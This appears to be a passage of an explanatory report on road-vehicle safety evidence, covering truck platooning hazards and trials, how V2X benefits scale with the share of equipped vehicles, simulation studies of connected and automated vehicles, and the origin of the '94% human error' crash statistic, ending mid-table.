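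The team identified 57 hazards, according to NHTSA's presentation of the results, *Hazard Analysis of Concept Heavy Truck Platooning Systems* (Svenson, 2021). They rated each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it. The ratings run from A up to D, with a category below A for the lowest risks. A hazard gets a D if it could kill, the situation arises often and it is hard to control. Each step down on any of the three scales lowers the rating by one level.

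The team then proposed safety measures, such as driver training and monitoring, and rated the hazards again. All but eight fell to the lowest category. Debris on the road kept a B, and so did a sudden swerve by the leader in the three-truck design, where the followers automatically steer along the leader's path. The other six ended at A:

- an unexpected stop in traffic
- a difference in tyre wear between the trucks
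- loss of steering in the leader of the two-truck design
- loss of steering in a follower of the three-truck design
- a cyber-attack on a follower's communications
- a motorcycle that cuts in between two trucks

Polinori and colleagues traced four of the hazards back to their possible causes and found two critical weaknesses: poorly trained drivers and failure of the collision mitigation system, which brakes automatically to avoid or soften a crash. They consider poor driver training much harder to test for, because an electronic system can fail in a limited number of ways, while a driver may face an almost endless variety of situations.

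Relying on drivers to take over is a serious weakness at short gaps. Polinori and colleagues warn that a following driver may not have time to react if the system hands back control just as the leader brakes. At 55 mph, a truck travels 37 metres in a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, about two and a half times the 15-metre gap. A driver can take over when a fault develops slowly, but not in a sudden emergency, when the short gap leaves the least room.

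The analysis cannot show whether platoons are safer than trucks driven separately. Manufacturers treat failure rates as proprietary, so the team could rank hazards but not estimate how many crashes those hazards would cause. Trucks driven separately also encounter debris, stopped traffic and steering failures, but the study did not rate the risks of driving separately.

### Trials on public roads

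Caltrans reports that its platoons have driven 23,500 miles without incident since 2014. About 9,000 of those miles were on a test track, which leaves 14,500 on public roads. The totals do not show how often drivers intervened.

At the average US rate of one police-reported crash per 530,000 miles, a vehicle would have a 3% chance of crashing in 14,500 miles. Even if it had no crashes over that distance, its true crash rate could be as high as one per 4,800 miles at 95% confidence, about 110 times the average. Caltrans nevertheless lists improved safety among the demonstrated benefits of platooning, although its tests demonstrate only faster, better-coordinated braking.

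Caltrans planned a larger follow-up test in which professional drivers would haul freight between California and Texas weekly for 50 weeks, with up to three trucks in a platoon and a fourth driven separately for comparison. The test would have addressed the second claim directly, but it never took place. Volvo insisted that the platooning system control the engine through the truck's standard adaptive cruise control, which switched off whenever the brakes were applied, so the driver would have had to restart it each time.

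Even that test would have been too small to compare crash rates. If each weekly run were a round trip of 2,800 miles, three platooning trucks would cover 420,000 miles in a year, and at the average rate they would be expected to have less than one police-reported crash in total. They would have to drive about 1.6 million miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that their rate was below average. Trucks on freeways probably crash less often per mile than the average vehicle, so a fair comparison would need even more miles.

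The European project ENSEMBLE set out to show that trucks from different manufacturers could platoon together, and ENSEMBLE (2022) reports driving up to seven brands of truck in real traffic. The EU provided €20 million, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Platooning becomes a reality in Europe* (2022). The project tested whether the trucks met its technical requirements, not whether platooning reduced crashes. At the average US rate, each of the seven trucks would have had to drive about 76,000 miles before the group could expect one police-reported crash.

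Alberta Motor Transport Association's *Cooperative Truck Platooning Systems Trial* (2022) describes a Canadian trial that was also scaled back. The organisers planned six months of driving between Calgary and Edmonton to study how platooning affects drivers, but cut this to three weeks after problems in a pilot. Nine drivers took part, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 20 to find differences between conditions. An instructor sat in the cab, which made it harder to study whether platooning makes drivers less attentive. The planned time gaps were 3 to 5 seconds, longer than the usual minimum for adaptive cruise control on trucks, so the trial provides little evidence about close following.

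None of these trials was large enough to measure a crash rate, and commercial use has not provided the data to do so either. In March 2019, *Peloton's 9 Safety Principles for Truck Platooning* (Lockridge, 2019) described the American company Peloton as getting closer to offering its two-truck system commercially. In May 2021, Mobility Engineering Tech's *Truck Platooning an Evolving Pathway to Full Autonomy* reported that another company, Locomation, had completed a pilot between Idaho and Oregon as a step towards convoys with a human driver only in the first truck. But in 2023 Caltrans described cooperative adaptive cruise control, the technology behind its platoons, as existing only in research prototypes. There is no clear evidence of widespread commercial platooning in 2026.

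Adaptive cruise control that works without messages between vehicles has spread much further. Caltrans estimated in 2023 that about two million heavy trucks on US roads had it. A new platoon would therefore often replace trucks that already brake automatically and follow at a longer gap, so comparing it only with human drivers would overstate its safety benefit.

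## How many vehicles must be equipped before the benefit appears?

Automatic emergency braking can prevent a crash even if only one car in the country has it, but a V2X radio is useless until another station sends it a message. Its benefit therefore depends on the penetration rate, the share of vehicles on the road that have the equipment. The rate at which the benefit appears varies with how many other stations can detect a hidden road user, who can receive the warning and how researchers measure risk.

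### The arithmetic of chance

If a fraction p of vehicles has the equipment and these vehicles mix at random with the rest, both vehicles in an encounter have it with probability p². This rule applies to messages in which vehicles report only on themselves.

Sharing sensor data improves the odds, because any equipped vehicle with a clear view can report the hidden object. If n other vehicles can detect it, the chance that none of them has the equipment is (1 − p)ⁿ. The approaching vehicle also needs the equipment to receive a report, so the chance that sharing helps it is

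p[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

With p = 0.25 and n = 3, this is 0.25 × (1 − 0.75³), or 14.5%.

| Penetration rate | One other vehicle can detect the object | Three can | Very many can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.3% | 14.5% | 25% |
| 50% | 25% | 43.8% | 50% |

With one observer, the formula reduces to p². With very many observers, the chance approaches p but cannot exceed it, because an approaching vehicle without a receiver cannot be warned. Doubling the penetration rate from 25% to 50% quadruples the benefit when there is one observer, but only doubles it when there are many.

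If a roadside sensor has a clear view and a working radio, the chance that an approaching vehicle can receive its data equals the penetration rate, p. At a penetration rate of 5%, that is 5% of approaching vehicles, compared with 0.25% if they depend on a single passing car, because both cars then need radios. Concentrating the equipped vehicles in one area also helps. If 5% of a country's vehicles had radios and all of them drove in a city with a tenth of the country's traffic, half of the city's vehicles would have one. Both vehicles would then have a radio in 25% of the city's encounters, or about 2.5% of the country's, ten times as many as if the equipped vehicles were mixed randomly across the country.

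Wang, de Veciana and colleagues used a similar chance model in *Performance and Scaling of Collaborative Sensing and Networking for Automated Driving Applications* (2018) to calculate how much of its surroundings a vehicle can sense. In dense traffic, a vehicle on its own covered about 20% of the area that mattered to it, but a participating vehicle covered more than 80% when 20% of vehicles shared their data. Sharing therefore revealed about three quarters of the hidden area, as the formula would predict for roughly six observers.

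Only the 20% of vehicles that took part gained 60 percentage points. The rest gained nothing, so the average gain across all traffic was about 12 points. The traffic was also extremely dense, with one vehicle per 57 square metres, or one every 14 metres in a lane 4 metres wide. Traffic that dense usually moves slowly, while the most dangerous hidden road users are on faster roads with fewer observers.

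### The risk left in recorded traffic

Wang and colleagues' 2026 analysis of occlusion applied their risk measure to recordings of real traffic. As the first section explained, the measure weights each moment of blocked view by k × Δv / d². k is largest, up to 3 metres, when the two road users could be in the same place within 0.6 seconds. It is at most 0.05 metres when one of them is standing still, so that parked cars do not dominate the result.

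Suppose two moving road users are 10 metres apart, their relative speed is 10 metres per second and k is 3. The weight is then 3 × 10 / 10², or 0.3. If the view stayed blocked for half a second at that weight, the score would be 150 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues classify scores of 50 to 200 milliseconds as medium risk and scores above 200 as high risk. Each road user's score comes from its worst single episode with another road user.

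The recordings came from drones that had filmed signalled intersections in Tianjin, Changchun, Chongqing and Xi'an, and from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, which had recorded a T-junction, a merging lane, a road with several forks and an ordinary road. They include the positions of road users that some drivers could not see, so Wang and colleagues did not have to guess what was behind each obstruction. The Chinese recordings last 20 minutes per city, but the Waymo ones last only 20 seconds each.

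Wang and colleagues then gave sharing equipment to vehicles at random. Every vehicle, equipped or not, had sensors that reached 75 metres in all directions. Equipped vehicles could exchange data when up to 200 metres apart and relay it to others further away. The table gives the average score of the riskiest tenth of road users, as a percentage of what it was without sharing. The second column averages 12 cases: encounters between vehicles in all eight places, and encounters between vehicles and pedestrians or riders in the four Chinese cities.

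| Penetration rate | Risk left, average | Risk left, lowest and highest case | Prediction of the p² rule | Prediction with three observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 89% | 85–93% | 94% | 86% |
| 50% | 75% | 65–82% | 75% | 56% |
| 75% | 51% | 35–64% | 44% | 26% |
| 90% | 31% | 16–42% | 19% | 10% |
| 100% | 3% | 0–25% | 0% | 0% |

Equipping half of all vehicles removes about a quarter of the risk, and equipping the other half removes nearly all the rest. Wang and colleagues conclude that 75 to 90% of vehicles must be equipped to produce a substantial benefit.

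The average matches the p² rule exactly at 50%, but this is partly a coincidence. Several vehicles can often detect the same hidden road user, which should leave less risk than p² predicts. The scoring raises the remaining risk because it keeps only the worst episode. If a cyclist is hidden from five vehicles that are about equally dangerous, and 90% of vehicles have the equipment, the chance that at least one of the five lacks it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. That one vehicle can keep the cyclist's score high even if the other four are warned.

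This may also explain why dense traffic needs a higher penetration rate in this analysis, even though it provides more observers. In busy Changchun, 42% of the risk between vehicles remained at a penetration rate of 90%, compared with 22% in quieter Tianjin. A measure that added up all the episodes would probably show a benefit at a lower penetration rate.

The 25% that remains when every vehicle is equipped comes from the merging lane, where some vehicles were hidden from all the others. On a real road, a hidden vehicle with a radio would normally report its own position. The model seems to include only what vehicles detect with their sensors, so it probably overstates the 25%.

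Two other assumptions make sharing look better than it would be: messages arrive instantly, and every driver or computer makes perfect use of them.

### Two answers from the same recordings

Two German researchers reached opposite results at a penetration rate of 25%, using the same set of drone recordings but different measures of risk.

Wolff and Xhoxhi (2024), in *Mitigating Vulnerable Road Users Occlusion Risk Via Collective Perception*, studied two intersections in Aachen. They drew a wedge in front of each vehicle, as long as its stopping distance, and a circle around each pedestrian or cyclist, with a radius equal to the distance the person covers in one second. Where the two overlapped, they checked whether the person was hidden from the vehicle. When 25% of vehicles shared data, the upper end of the risk range fell by 88% at one intersection and by 40% at the other.

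The larger fall was at the intersection with many parked cars. Parked cars block the view, but in this simulation some of them also shared what their sensors detected. Real parked cars would have to keep their sensors and radios running to do this, so the 88% is probably too high.

Xhoxhi and Wolff (2024), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Vulnerable Road User Safety*, took the path of each car into account. They measured the time t between the moment a car first learns of a person and the moment the two could reach the same place, and converted it to a risk of

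1 / (1 + e^(1.5(t − 2.5)))

Across four intersections, sharing perception data brought no improvement when 25% of vehicles were equipped. When all vehicles were equipped, the median risk fell from 0.61 to 0.34, a drop of 44%. The risk depends on how far ahead a car learns of a person, with 1 second giving a risk of 0.90 and 2.5 seconds giving 0.5. At full adoption, the typical car learned of the person 2.9 seconds ahead instead of 2.2.

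The benefit was small partly because cars' own sensors typically already detected 96% of the pedestrians and cyclists within 25 metres. Traffic was also light, with about 15 road users in view at a time, so when 25% of cars were equipped, there was often no second equipped car to share detections with.

The second measure is closer to crash risk because it leaves out hidden people whom the car will not meet. By that measure, 25% appears too low at quiet intersections without roadside sensors. Both studies assume that no messages are lost.

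### Warnings for vehicles that cannot send

Wang and colleagues also tested an asymmetric scheme, in which some vehicles send and receive warnings and those without equipment for sharing only receive them. When a connected robotaxi detects a hidden pedestrian, it broadcasts a warning to everyone nearby, and ordinary cars pass it to their drivers through a display or sound.

For encounters between vehicles in Tianjin, the average scores of the riskiest tenth were:

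| Share of vehicles that send | Usual scheme | Everyone else can receive |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 124 ms | 124 ms |
| 25% | 104 ms | 18 ms |
| 50% | 59 ms | 4 ms |
| 75% | 43 ms | 0.3 ms |
| 90% | 16 ms | 0.02 ms |

The asymmetric scheme leaves less risk with 25% of vehicles sending than the usual scheme does with 75%. This ranking stayed the same when Wang and colleagues changed the risk coefficients, the safety margin and the prediction time in nine ways.

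This follows from the chance formula. In the usual scheme, at a penetration rate of 75%, a quarter of vehicles cannot receive anything, so sharing can help at most 75% of all vehicles. If every vehicle can receive, the first p in the formula disappears and the chance becomes 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 25% of vehicles sending and five observers, that is 76%, just above the usual scheme's 75% limit. With three observers it is only 58%, so the advantage depends on having many vehicles that can detect the danger.

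A penetration rate of 25% greatly understates the equipment the scheme needs, because every remaining vehicle must have a compatible radio receiver, a way to locate itself accurately enough to use the message, and a display or loudspeaker for the driver. Wang and colleagues call these vehicles "non-connected", but they are better described as connected vehicles that cannot transmit. Such a receiver would still cost less than lidar and a full two-way system, and a country could require it sooner.

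If only half of the non-sending vehicles had a receiver, 62.5% of all vehicles could receive warnings, and with five observers the chance of help would fall from 76% to 48%. It would fall by the same amount if all the non-sending vehicles had receivers but their drivers ignored half of the warnings. Only about half of the drivers in Wyoming's pilot slowed down after a warning about a work zone or winter weather, so this loss could be large.

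Better sensors, as well as communication, contribute to the fall in risk within each column. In this test, sending vehicles could detect objects all around them, while the others had a forward view of 120 degrees. Replacing an ordinary car with a sending one therefore reduces risk even if the car never exchanges a message. This happens in both columns, so it does not explain the difference between the schemes.

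### What 49 simulation studies show together

The studies above deal with hidden road users. A much larger group of simulations counts conflicts of all kinds as "connected and autonomous vehicles" replace human-driven ones. Taheri and colleagues pooled 354 results from 49 such studies, published between 2015 and 2024. Their final estimates are much lower than their first ones:

| Penetration rate | Fall in conflicts, first estimate | Fall in conflicts, final estimate |
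|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| 30% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| 40% | 21.7% | 9.4% |
| 50% | 29.4% | 17.7% |
| 70% | 38.7% | 28.5% |
| 90% | 49.0% | 39.4% |

Part of the reduction comes from correcting for publication bias, the tendency of disappointing results to stay unpublished. If small, imprecise studies report larger benefits than precise ones, some small studies with poor results may be missing. Begg's and Egger's tests detected this pattern at penetration rates from 10 to 60%, but not at 80 or 90%. Taheri and colleagues then used trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing and adds hypothetical ones to balance the published results. At 50% penetration, this correction alone lowered the estimated benefit from 29.4% to 17.7%.

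The rest comes from removing outliers. At 30%, Taheri and colleagues excluded a study of a freeway merging area that had found 88.7% fewer conflicts, and the estimated reduction fell from 18.5% to 8.0%. At 40%, they excluded one study that had found a reduction of 97.0% and another that had found reductions of 13.1% and 1.4%. They argue that these studies covered small or idealised settings, such as single intersections, which do not represent a whole road network.

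Both corrections have problems. The bias tests need a standard error for each result, and Taheri and colleagues calculated it as

√(S(1 − S) / (N − 1))

where S is the fall in conflicts as a fraction and N is the number of simulation runs. This formula suits the share of yes-or-no trials that succeed, but a percentage fall in conflicts is a different kind of quantity. It gives small benefits small errors, whatever the quality of the study. The two results from the study excluded at 40% show this. The fall of 13.1% has a standard error of 7.7 percentage points and the fall of 1.4% has one of 2.7, so the smaller result would count about eight times as much before any adjustment for differences between studies.

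As a result, small benefits look precise and larger ones imprecise, which is the pattern the tests treat as a sign of bias. The tests could therefore indicate bias at low penetration rates even if no study were missing. The formula also gives no usable error when conflicts increase, because S is then negative and the square root has no real value.

At 90%, Taheri and colleagues removed a single result, which was a 45% reduction, and the pooled estimate dropped from 49.0% to 39.4%. Removing a below-average value would normally raise the average, so the drop must come from changes in the weights or in the correction for missing studies, and it shows how unstable the estimate is.

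Taheri and colleagues report that a power function fits their final estimates almost perfectly. Part of this smoothness comes from their choice of what to remove, because they looked for outliers only at 30, 40 and 90%, where the trend was irregular. The shape is still informative, because the estimates rise roughly with p to the power of 1.25, much closer to a straight line than to p². One would expect this if much of the benefit came from automation, which can help a vehicle that has no equipped partner nearby.

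The pooled figures cannot confirm this explanation because they do not separate the effects of automation and connectivity. The 17.7% that Taheri and colleagues report at 50% penetration is therefore not an estimate of what V2X alone would achieve. They call for separate estimates of the two effects.

### A motorway study with much larger benefits

*Evaluating the Safety Impact of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles on Motorways* (Papadoulis, Quddus and Imprialou, 2019) reported a far larger benefit. The study simulated traffic on the M1 in England between junctions 19 and 21 for one late-morning hour on each weekday. Conflicts fell by 12 to 47% when 25% of vehicles were connected and autonomous, by 50 to 80% at 50%, and by 90 to 94% at 100%.

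With 25% of cars equipped, the benefit depended on traffic volume. Conflicts fell by 47% on Friday, the busiest day, compared with 12% on Wednesday.

The totals for all five days reveal a simple pattern:

| Penetration rate | Conflicts | Fall | Fall if one equipped vehicle made an encounter safe | Fall if both had to be equipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,212 | – | – | – |
| 25% | 3,295 | 37% | 44% | 6% |
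| 50% | 1,560 | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| 75% | 573 | 89% | 94% | 56% |
| 100% | 354 | 93% | 100% | 100% |

The fourth column is 1 − (1 − p)², the chance that at least one of two vehicles is equipped when p is the share of vehicles with the equipment. The simulated results follow it closely because the equipped cars were rarely in conflicts. When half the vehicles were equipped, only 14% of conflicts involved an equipped car. The figure would have been 75% if equipped cars had been as likely to be in conflicts as human-driven cars and had mixed with them at random.

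Most of the gap between this study and the pooled estimate therefore seems to come from how well the equipped cars drive in the simulation. Papadoulis and colleagues adjusted their simulated human drivers to match traffic counts and radar measurements from the same motorway, but they had no such data for automated cars. They assumed the cars' computers and sensors never fail. The simulated equipped cars also drive more cautiously behind human-driven ones.

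The equipped cars met each other more often than chance would predict, because each searched up to 200 metres around it for another equipped car and changed lanes to follow it at a gap of 0.6 seconds. When 75% of cars were equipped, they often formed platoons of eight or more, which left the human-driven cars largely in lanes of their own.

The method of counting conflicts also favours platoons. The program logged a conflict when the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds, but this time is undefined for two cars travelling at the same speed, however short the gap between them. A platoon that would crash if its leader braked hard can therefore pass through the simulation without a logged conflict. On Monday, the average journey also took 20% longer with all cars equipped (874 seconds) than with none, because long platoons formed behind slow leaders.

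Papadoulis and colleagues also studied a single motorway in free-flowing traffic, while Taheri and colleagues combined many kinds of road and then lowered their estimate with the corrections described above. Even before those corrections, their estimate with half of vehicles equipped was 29.4%, less than half of the 70% on the M1.

Other simulations differ in both the size of the benefit and how it grows with the share of equipped vehicles. Miqdady, de Oña and colleagues (2023), in *Studying traffic safety during the transition period*, simulated a motorway with a mixture of human-driven cars and cars at four levels of automation. Conflicts fell by 18.9% when highly automated vehicles made up only 5% of traffic, and by 94.1% when they made up all of it. The 18.9% reduction does not show that 5% is enough, because the traffic also included cars with simpler driver assistance.

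Antonakaki, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Automation Systems Penetration and Traffic Safety*, simulated a district of Madrid and found that conflicts did not fall steadily as the share of vehicles with driving automation rose. Conflicts were most frequent at shares of 40% and 100%. The most severe ones, with a time to collision of zero, peaked at 10% and were much rarer at 100%.

The definition of a conflict may account for part of this result. Antonakaki and colleagues report using a threshold of 0.5 seconds for automated vehicles, a value from the European project LEVITATE, and 1.5 seconds for human-driven ones. Yet most of the conflicts at full penetration had a time to collision of 0.9 to 1.3 seconds, which the lower threshold should have excluded. Miqdady and colleagues list studies with thresholds of 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds for automated vehicles. An encounter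 at 1.0 second counts as a conflict in some of these studies but not in others, so a lower threshold can produce an apparent safety benefit without any change in driving.

### Vehicles and rules in 2026

*未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (范, 2026) reports from market data that carmakers in China delivered 344,000 passenger cars with factory-fitted C-V2X in the first half of 2026, or 4.03% of new cars. That was 13.6% more than a year earlier. The share of all cars on the road must be lower, because most of them are older. Even if 4% of all cars had C-V2X, both cars would have it in only about one in 600 random encounters between two cars.

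A factory radio may not share sensor data, so the penetration rate for cooperative perception is probably even lower. China has also installed more than 11,000 roadside units, which can help equipped cars even before other drivers buy radios.

Carmakers have had little reason to install C-V2X faster. China's technical standards for it are only recommendations, and an executive at a company that supplies the equipment told 范 that some carmakers expect large screens to sell more cars. Buyers might agree, because under the chance formula the first person with a radio gets no benefit from it when no other car has one.

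New rules may change this. In July 2026, China's transport ministry published a draft standard that would require C-V2X in new commercial coaches, trucks and tractor units, starting 25 months after the standard takes effect. An anonymous industry source told 范 that work had also begun on a requirement for vehicles more generally. The 2027 version of C-NCAP, China's safety rating for new cars, raises the number of C-V2X tests from three to six, including one with a hidden car crossing the road. India plans to require C-V2X in all new motor vehicles, including motorcycles, from October 2028.

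Comparable counts for the United States and Europe are hard to find. The three American pilots equipped just over 4,000 vehicles, a tiny share of the national fleet. NHTSA proposed in 2017 to require radios in new cars but withdrew the proposal in 2023. In 2020, the Federal Communications Commission reassigned more than half of the radio band reserved for vehicle safety to uses such as Wi-Fi, and chose C-V2X for the rest. The US government has since drawn up a national deployment plan, which does not require carmakers to install anything.

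Cars with Wi-Fi-based radios cannot communicate directly with cars that use C-V2X, the cellular alternative. If a share p of cars is equipped and half of those use each kind of radio, the chance that two cars can exchange messages is p²/2 instead of p². Europe has been divided over which to use. In 2019, EU member states rejected a regulation that would have favoured a Wi-Fi-based system. 范 reports that European policy has since become neutral between the two and that Audi, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen have chosen C-V2X for future development.

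Even a strict requirement takes years to have much effect, because it applies only to new vehicles. If a country replaced one-fifteenth of its vehicles each year (an illustrative figure), 25% of its vehicles would be equipped after almost 4 years, 50% after 7.5 years and 90% after 13.5 years. At that pace, India would reach 50% in 2036 and 90% in 2042.

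## How much depends on the way human error is modelled?

According to Shetty and colleagues, developers of automated vehicles claim that their technology will eventually eliminate the 94% of crashes caused by human error. The number comes from a survey of American crashes, but the survey did not find that human error causes 94% of crashes or estimate how many crashes a computer would avoid. Other researchers estimate that a computer would avoid about a half or a third. In simulations, the result depends heavily on how the simulated human drivers behave.

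### Where the 94% comes from

Between July 2005 and December 2007, investigators for NHTSA went to crash scenes across the United States before the police had cleared them. They interviewed drivers and witnesses and examined the road and the outside of the vehicles. NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) reports on 5,471 of these crashes, weighted to represent about 2.19 million. Each happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, led to an ambulance being sent, and left at least one car or other light vehicle needing a tow.

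For each crash, the investigators identified the event that made the collision unavoidable, such as a car leaving its lane. They then assigned that event a critical reason, which NHTSA describes as "often the last failure in the causal chain". They normally chose only one per crash and attributed it to a driver, a vehicle or the environment. NHTSA's fact sheet *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) attributes the critical reason to drivers in an estimated 2,046,000 crashes, or 94%. Vehicles, the environment and unknown reasons account for about 2% each. An updated edition (2018) repeats the 94% figure and adds that "in none of these crashes was the assignment intended to blame the driver".

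Many people have used the figure to blame drivers anyway, which Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) criticises. Two residents of Maine attached the fact sheet to testimony against the state's vehicle inspections, because it assigns only 2% of crashes to vehicles. But the investigators did not inspect the vehicles in detail and mostly recorded faults visible from outside, such as worn tyres, so the 2% is probably too low.

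### Why a critical reason is not a cause

Two crashes from the survey show how much depends on which factor investigators choose as the critical reason. In the first, a pickup truck with less than a millimetre of tread on its rear tyres lost control on a wet, curving highway as its driver accelerated to pass a minivan. The investigators assigned the critical reason to the driver, who was going too fast for heavy rain. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) describes the second, in which a car with no tread on its rear tyres slid off a wet downhill curve. The investigators assigned the critical reason to the tyres and listed speed as an associated factor. The two crashes involved similar factors, but only the first counts towards the 94%.

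NHTSA acknowledges that the choice of critical reason can be subjective. Its margin of error for the 94%, plus or minus 2.2 percentage points, covers sampling error but not subjectivity in that choice. Giving a single reason for each crash also leaves out other problems. The investigators noted a problem with the road, usually a wet or slick surface, for 16% of vehicles, but gave the road or weather as the critical reason in only 2% of crashes. They did not judge whether each problem had contributed to the crash.

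Replacing the driver prevents a crash only if the computer would have done better. In one case, a woman turned left across the path of a car that a truck had hidden from her. The investigators recorded a driver error, "turned with obstructed view", but an automated car relying on its own sensors could not have seen the other car either.

Automated vehicles could also prevent some crashes outside the 94%. In another case, a driver passed a stop sign that leaves had completely covered, and the investigators assigned the critical reason to the road. An automated car with the sign stored in its map might have stopped. A computer that slowed down for standing water might also have kept the car with bald tyres on the road.

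### A half or a third

Shetty and colleagues cite an estimate that overt human error, such as driving while impaired or breaking traffic rules, accounts for about 50% of crashes. They think automated vehicles could eventually eliminate these crashes, although in 2020, when they were writing, such vehicles still made overt errors. They attribute much of the other half to missing information, such as a hidden car or a driver who does not let others merge. In a follow-up, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*, Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues write that it is unclear whether automation would avoid many of the crashes for which no driver is directly responsible.

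The evidence cited also includes a study of 3.7 million General Motors vehicles with driver-assistance features. Each feature reduced the crashes it was meant to prevent, by between 3% and 81%. These results are only a rough guide to automation, because some of the features only warn the driver, who may not respond.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers, went back to the files of NHTSA's survey. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, looked at all the driver-related factors in each crash instead of only the last one. They sorted these factors into five groups:

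- sensing and perceiving, such as distraction or a blocked view
- predicting, such as misjudging a gap or what another driver will do
- planning and deciding, such as speeding or following too closely
- execution, such as steering too sharply to avoid something
- incapacitation by alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep

They then imagined that every vehicle was automated and made the same mistakes as people, except that it perceived better than a human and could not be incapacitated. Such vehicles would avoid crashes that involved only sensing errors (23%) and crashes with an incapacitated driver (10%). The other 67% could still happen. Planning errors played a part in 41% of all crashes, execution errors in 23% and prediction errors in 17%. These percentages overlap because one crash can involve several errors.

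The estimated share of crashes that better sensing could prevent depends heavily on whether every contributing factor is counted or only the critical reason. NHTSA's investigators gave a failure to recognise a hazard as the critical reason in 39% of all crashes. Mueller and colleagues, however, did not count a crash as preventable by better sensing alone if a distracted driver was also speeding.

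IIHS's *Human error and self-driving cars* (2020) attributes 61% of crashes to poor driving decisions, a broad group that includes misjudging other drivers. Together with the 23% and the 10%, this makes 94%. IIHS therefore does not dispute how often drivers make mistakes, but it doubts that a computer would avoid all of them.

The half and the third are not competing measurements of one quantity, because they include different crashes. Applied to some typical cases, the definitions give these results:

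| What went wrong | In the 94% | In the half (overt error) | In the third (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver fell asleep | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The driver was speeding | Yes | Yes | No |
| The driver misjudged the speed of an oncoming car | Yes | No | No |
| A truck hid the other car | Yes | No | Yes, if nothing else went wrong |
| A tyre burst | No | No | No |

The case of a hidden car is the most relevant to cooperative perception. IIHS groups blocked views with distraction and assumes that better sensors would solve both, but an automated car may need shared data to detect a car behind a truck. Part of the 23% may therefore come from shared data rather than automation.

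Hidden vehicles seem to explain only a small part of the half of crashes that Shetty and colleagues do not attribute to overt error. NHTSA's investigators recorded a view blocked by the road's design, an object or another vehicle for about 80,000 of the vehicles in the survey's weighted total. Even if each was in a separate crash, they would account for under 4% of crashes. The true share could be higher, because drivers cannot always tell investigators what they failed to see, and the survey probably missed many pedestrian crashes, which often leave the car drivable.

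### The industry's reply

PAVE, an industry coalition that promotes public education about automated vehicles, replied the day IIHS announced its results. In its *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020), PAVE objects that developers can program a car never to speed or break traffic laws. It attributes 38% of crashes to such behaviour and adds the 34% that early reports gave for sensing and incapacitation (the published paper gives 33%). PAVE presents the total, 72%, as the study's own estimate for vehicles that obey the law. According to Automotive Fleet's *Industry Group Disputes IIHS Study on Life-Saving Potential of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), PAVE also argued that no developer had even hinted at letting riders trade safety for speed.

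PAVE is right that the lower estimate depends on how developers design their vehicles. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) likewise says that automation might prevent only about a third of crashes if the vehicles "drive too much like people". IIHS argues that preventing the rest would require developers to put safety ahead of what riders want, for example by making vehicles drive more slowly than a human would where there are many pedestrians.

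But 72% is close to the most that obeying the law could achieve. The 38% is the sum of speeding (23%) and illegal manoeuvres (15%), so it counts a crash twice if it involved both. The sum also assumes that no speeding driver would have crashed at a legal speed. A legal speed can still be too fast, as when the car with bald tyres slid off the road while travelling near the speed limit. Mueller calls obeying traffic laws a starting point and argues that vehicles must also drive defensively and adapt to conditions.

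PAVE also describes the one-third figure as a share of road deaths, but IIHS counted crashes. Only 0.8% of the drivers in NHTSA's survey died, so the errors behind the surveyed crashes may differ from those behind fatal ones.

More recent evidence is closer to PAVE's figure. *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), from GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, reports that IIHS found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile for Waymo's vehicles. However, those vehicles share the road with human drivers, while the 2020 estimate assumed that every vehicle was automated.

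### Simulated drivers who cannot crash

Traffic simulations do not start from a share of crashes caused by human error. Instead, each simulated driver follows a rule for keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead. A common one is the intelligent driver model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It sets the driver's acceleration to

a[1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²]

where a is the car's maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, s the gap ahead and s* the gap the driver wants. When both cars travel at the same speed, s* is a minimum distance plus v times a chosen time gap. With 2 metres and 1.5 seconds, a driver at 25 metres per second wants a gap of 39.5 metres.

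If a is 1 m/s² and the actual gap is 20 metres, the last term adds 3.9 m/s² of braking. At 10 metres it adds 15.6 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can manage. In its basic form the rule also has no reaction time, so a simulated driver never looks away, can brake without limit, and will hardly ever hit the car in front.

*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026) simulates one car following another. With the model's default settings, the following car kept such a large gap that it never hit the leader, however the leader braked. When Laughter varied the settings to represent drivers from timid to aggressive, the follower hit the leader in about 30% of 4,200 tests in which the leader braked suddenly.

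If simulated humans never crash, automation has no crashes to prevent, so most researchers count conflicts instead. The number of conflicts also depends on how the simulated humans are set to drive. Suppose all human drivers react in 1.5 seconds and all cars brake equally well. A follower then avoids a collision if its time gap is longer than its reaction time. When the leader brakes hard, none of the human drivers crash if the programmer gives them a gap of 2 seconds, and all of them crash if the gap is 1 second. An automated car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and keeps a 1-second gap would prevent no crashes in the first simulation and every crash in the second.

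Real drivers vary, so the effect is less extreme, but it is still large. Laughter also took 745,540 moments of car-following recorded on an expressway in Nanjing and calculated what would have happened if the car in front had suddenly braked. The first two columns below give the results for moments classed as safe based on time to collision. The third shows how many of the resulting collisions an automated car would avoid if it reacted in 0.5 seconds and otherwise drove the same way.

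| Assumed human reaction time | Moments that would end in a collision | Reduction credited to automation |
|---|---|---|
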